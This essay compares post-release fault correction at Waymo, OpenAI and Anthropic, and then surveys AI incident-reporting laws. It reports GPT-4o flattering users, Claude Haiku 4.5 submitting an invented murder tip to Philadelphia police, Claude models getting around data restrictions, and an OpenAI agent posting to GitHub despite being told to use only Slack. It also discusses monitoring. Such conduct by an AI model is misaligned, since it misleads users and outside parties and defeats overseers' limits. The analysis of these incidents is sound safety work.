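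*a* − *bN*

The number of hidden faults stops changing when *N* = *a*/*b*. If a company introduces one fault every five months (*a* = 0.2) and has a 10 percent chance of finding each hidden fault in a given month (*b* = 0.1), the number will settle at about two, however long the company keeps correcting faults.

In this model, correction limits the number of faults but never brings it to zero. Faults show up sooner in a larger fleet, which raises *b*, but each hidden fault also does harm more often. Better testing before release lowers *a* without exposing anyone to the faults, which is a good reason not to rely on deployment to find them instead.

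It is also unclear how much a company learns about its next system from the current one. If any of Waymo's 6th generation cars were among those that entered closed lanes in the autumn, what Waymo learned in the spring had not fully transferred to that system.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's best reply is that its cars crash much less than human drivers do. The latest peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers that covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It compares the crashes in Waymo's federal crash reports with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. It sorts the crashes into 11 types.

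Waymo's largest improvement over human drivers was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where it had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). It also had statistically significantly fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or a death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

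Waymo adjusts the human figures by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and by raising the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent not reported to the police. Removing the second adjustment, which looks generous to Waymo, would only lower the reduction from 82 percent to about 74.

The best independent check is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Robotaxi companies report tiny scrapes that human drivers often don't, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.

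Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91 percent lower than human drivers did. Waymo's overall rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though the sample there was very small.

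The critics' main points concern what the figures leave out:

- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more severe crashes of several companies' driverless cars with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28 percent to 44, which removes about 42 percent of the gap. This concerns how often a crash injures someone, and doesn't affect how often the cars crash.
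- **Deaths.** "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would be six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been in three, there would still be a 15 percent chance of a result that good or better with no real improvement.
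- **Freeways.** The IIHS study leaves them out, as Waymo's own comparison does.
- **Harm without a collision.** Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS study does not count passing a school bus, parking in a bike lane or blocking an emergency vehicle.

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less on ordinary streets is still strong. Different researchers using different methods found large reductions. Empty cars have no one inside to be injured, but that can't explain the reductions, because airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes did, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

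### Why a safer car can keep making the same mistake

The crash figures barely reflect the failures in the recalls. Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents off public roads and didn't count being struck by a parking gate arm as a crash, which leaves out much of what the gate and chain recall covered. The failures behind seven of the recalls injured nobody, so they had no effect on Waymo's injury rate.

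Even a fault that injures people may barely change the average injury rate. If a fault hurt someone once every 50 million miles, it would injure about four people a year in a fleet driving four million miles a week. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles and, after rounding, would still be 82 percent below that of human drivers. The fault would still be well worth a recall, because it would be hurting about four people a year in the same way.

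The figures also combine every software version that has driven without a human. Waymo reasonably argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for reliable statistics, but the total is therefore little help in judging any one release. If a bad release doubled the injury rate for nine weeks while the fleet was driving two million miles a week, it would add about 12 injury crashes to the 180, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 percent to 81.

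A city needs Waymo's overall crash rate to decide whether the company should operate at all. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The recalls are useful for narrower decisions, such as what to do about closed freeway lanes. A regulator can keep the cars off freeways without stopping the rest of the service. This preserves nearly all the benefit that Waymo has measured, because that benefit comes from ordinary streets.

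Waymo wrote that it decides whether its cars are safe enough before release, by testing each software version against set criteria, and that it uses crash figures afterwards as a check rather than as proof. Teoh and colleagues likewise wrote that a lower crash rate than humans does not mean a system is "safe", since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

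OpenAI's best-known correction of a released language model took five days. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

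By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had a big advantage over Waymo here because it could bring back an earlier version that it knew. Waymo could in principle have done the same for the school bus fault, since its August 2025 release had caused it. But restoring an old version works only when the company knows which update caused the problem, and it also undoes every other change in that update.

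OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more detailed than any in Waymo's recall reports. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

The tests before release missed this because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but the company went with the favorable numbers. A car that hits a pole would not be missed in this way, because the crash produces an alarming record. Flattery gets a chatbot good ratings, so a larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

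After a small trial, OpenAI released the new version of GPT‑4o to everyone within about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By comparison, Waymo took 13 days to update 3,871 cars in June 2026. With a slower release, OpenAI could have seen the complaints while most people still had the old version.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, test for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates.

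OpenAI's return to the old version didn't undo the advice people had already received. The company could count ratings, but it couldn't easily tell whether someone had quit a job or stopped taking medicine after a flattering answer, so the speed of the correction is a poor measure of the harm.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test that Anthropic was running on the live internet. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was about the murder and contained a police tip form.

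Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

The police dated the tip to July 18, as *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) also reports. Their system marked it as spam, and nobody investigated it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic published its account on October 9, along with accounts of other incidents in which Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers or got around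 restrictions on paid data. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

This table sets both cases beside the school bus recall, with the later steps in days after the first known event.

| | School buses (Waymo) | Flattering update (OpenAI) | False tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | September 22, 2025 | April 24, 2025 | July 18, 2026 |
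| First protective step | 44 | 3 | 83 or earlier |
| Last copy corrected | 56 | 5 | None reported |
| Company's full public account | 79 | 8 | 83 |

Anthropic's protective step resembles Waymo's freeway restrictions, but it applied only to Anthropic's own tests. If customers use an agent (a model that acts on its own) to book travel or order supplies, the company that provides it can't cut the agent's internet access without taking away the product.

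The police were right to object. The harm was small because a spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, caught the tip. Otherwise, a detective could have spent days on it. The people who run the affected website can also best check what the agent did there, so the company should tell them as soon as it knows.

### Which conditions hold for software agents

**A clear sign of failure** is often missing. The false tip was a successful form submission, so a program that looks for errors would have found none. OpenAI had a harder version of this problem with its long-running model, where each step could look acceptable although the whole sequence was not. It now uses a monitor that reviews the entire sequence and can pause the work. That is sensible, but somebody has to specify what the monitor should look for, and nobody had thought to forbid the action that led to the false tip.

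**Bounded harm** depends on what the system can reach. A car can kill someone, but only where it is driving. An AI agent can affect a police department, a software project or a company's accounts from anywhere, and some of its actions are permanent. OpenAI's long-running model posted a result on a public GitHub page after OpenAI had told it to use only the messaging service Slack. The company closed the post quickly, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. The leak was a useful technique for training small models, but closing the post would not have helped much if it had been a password or someone's medical record.

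**Complete logs** are the easiest condition for agents to meet, at least when the company runs the agents itself. Anthropic could quote the tip word for word, so it had a record, but finding it took weeks because nothing had marked it as important. Waymo likewise had a record of the September school bus event but missed its significance. Logs are therefore useful only if something searches them for the right behavior.

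When a company runs a model only on its own computers, it controls every copy, which is why OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in a day. If anyone can download a model, its developer can still publish a better version, but it can't make people stop using the old one and may never learn what their copies do.

Developers can restrict how an AI system is used immediately during tests and early releases, as both Anthropic and OpenAI showed. This becomes harder as customers build their work around the system.

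Tests built from past failures are necessary, but they are weak evidence about failures of an unfamiliar kind. After its repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access, but Waymo's June freeway software also looked sound for 14 weeks before the autumn entries.

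### Laws that require reports of AI incidents

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have created duties to report some AI incidents. All three set a much higher threshold than NHTSA's Standing General Order does for robotaxis.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order, for automated driving | Crashes with injuries, deployed airbags or more than about $1,000 of damage | Five days if serious, otherwise monthly |
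| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (since January 2026) | Death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen or altered models, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
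| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025, in effect from January 2027) | Similar severe incidents | 72 hours |

Very likely, none of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the false tip, because it hurt nobody and damaged nothing. The GPT-4o update came before the AI duties applied. If it happened today, the EU rule might cover it, but only if someone could trace serious harm to a person's health to the model's answers. The behavior of OpenAI's long-running model comes closest to California's category for deception, but that category requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and posting a training technique on GitHub falls far short of that.

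The deadlines have the same weakness as the recall rules. California's 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't notice a failure has nothing to report. The Philadelphia police complained about both slow detection and slow reporting, and such a deadline addresses only the reporting.

A reporting rule for agents would be more useful if it were triggered by what the agent did, whether or not anyone was hurt. For example, the law could require a company that learns its agent has entered an outside system without permission, or submitted false information to it, to tell the system's owner within a few days. That rule would have covered the Philadelphia tip. It would also avoid the gap in the Standing General Order, which leaves out failures without a crash.

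Reporting forms should also ask for specific facts, such as what the agent submitted and when the company found out, because a company's own description tends to favor the company. Jang had a language model read companies' written accounts of their crashes and compared the results with the fixed fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model reached that conclusion from the written account in only seven. Many accounts also left out that police had been involved.

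Regulators also need to know how much the systems are used. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data and federal rules don't require it. Without such data, researchers have to rely on rough estimates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the miles that autonomous cars drove in California, although some of the incidents happened elsewhere. The resulting rate, 1.67 per million miles, is hard to interpret, as the paper acknowledges. For software agents, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of tasks they carried out and how many of those could affect someone else's system.
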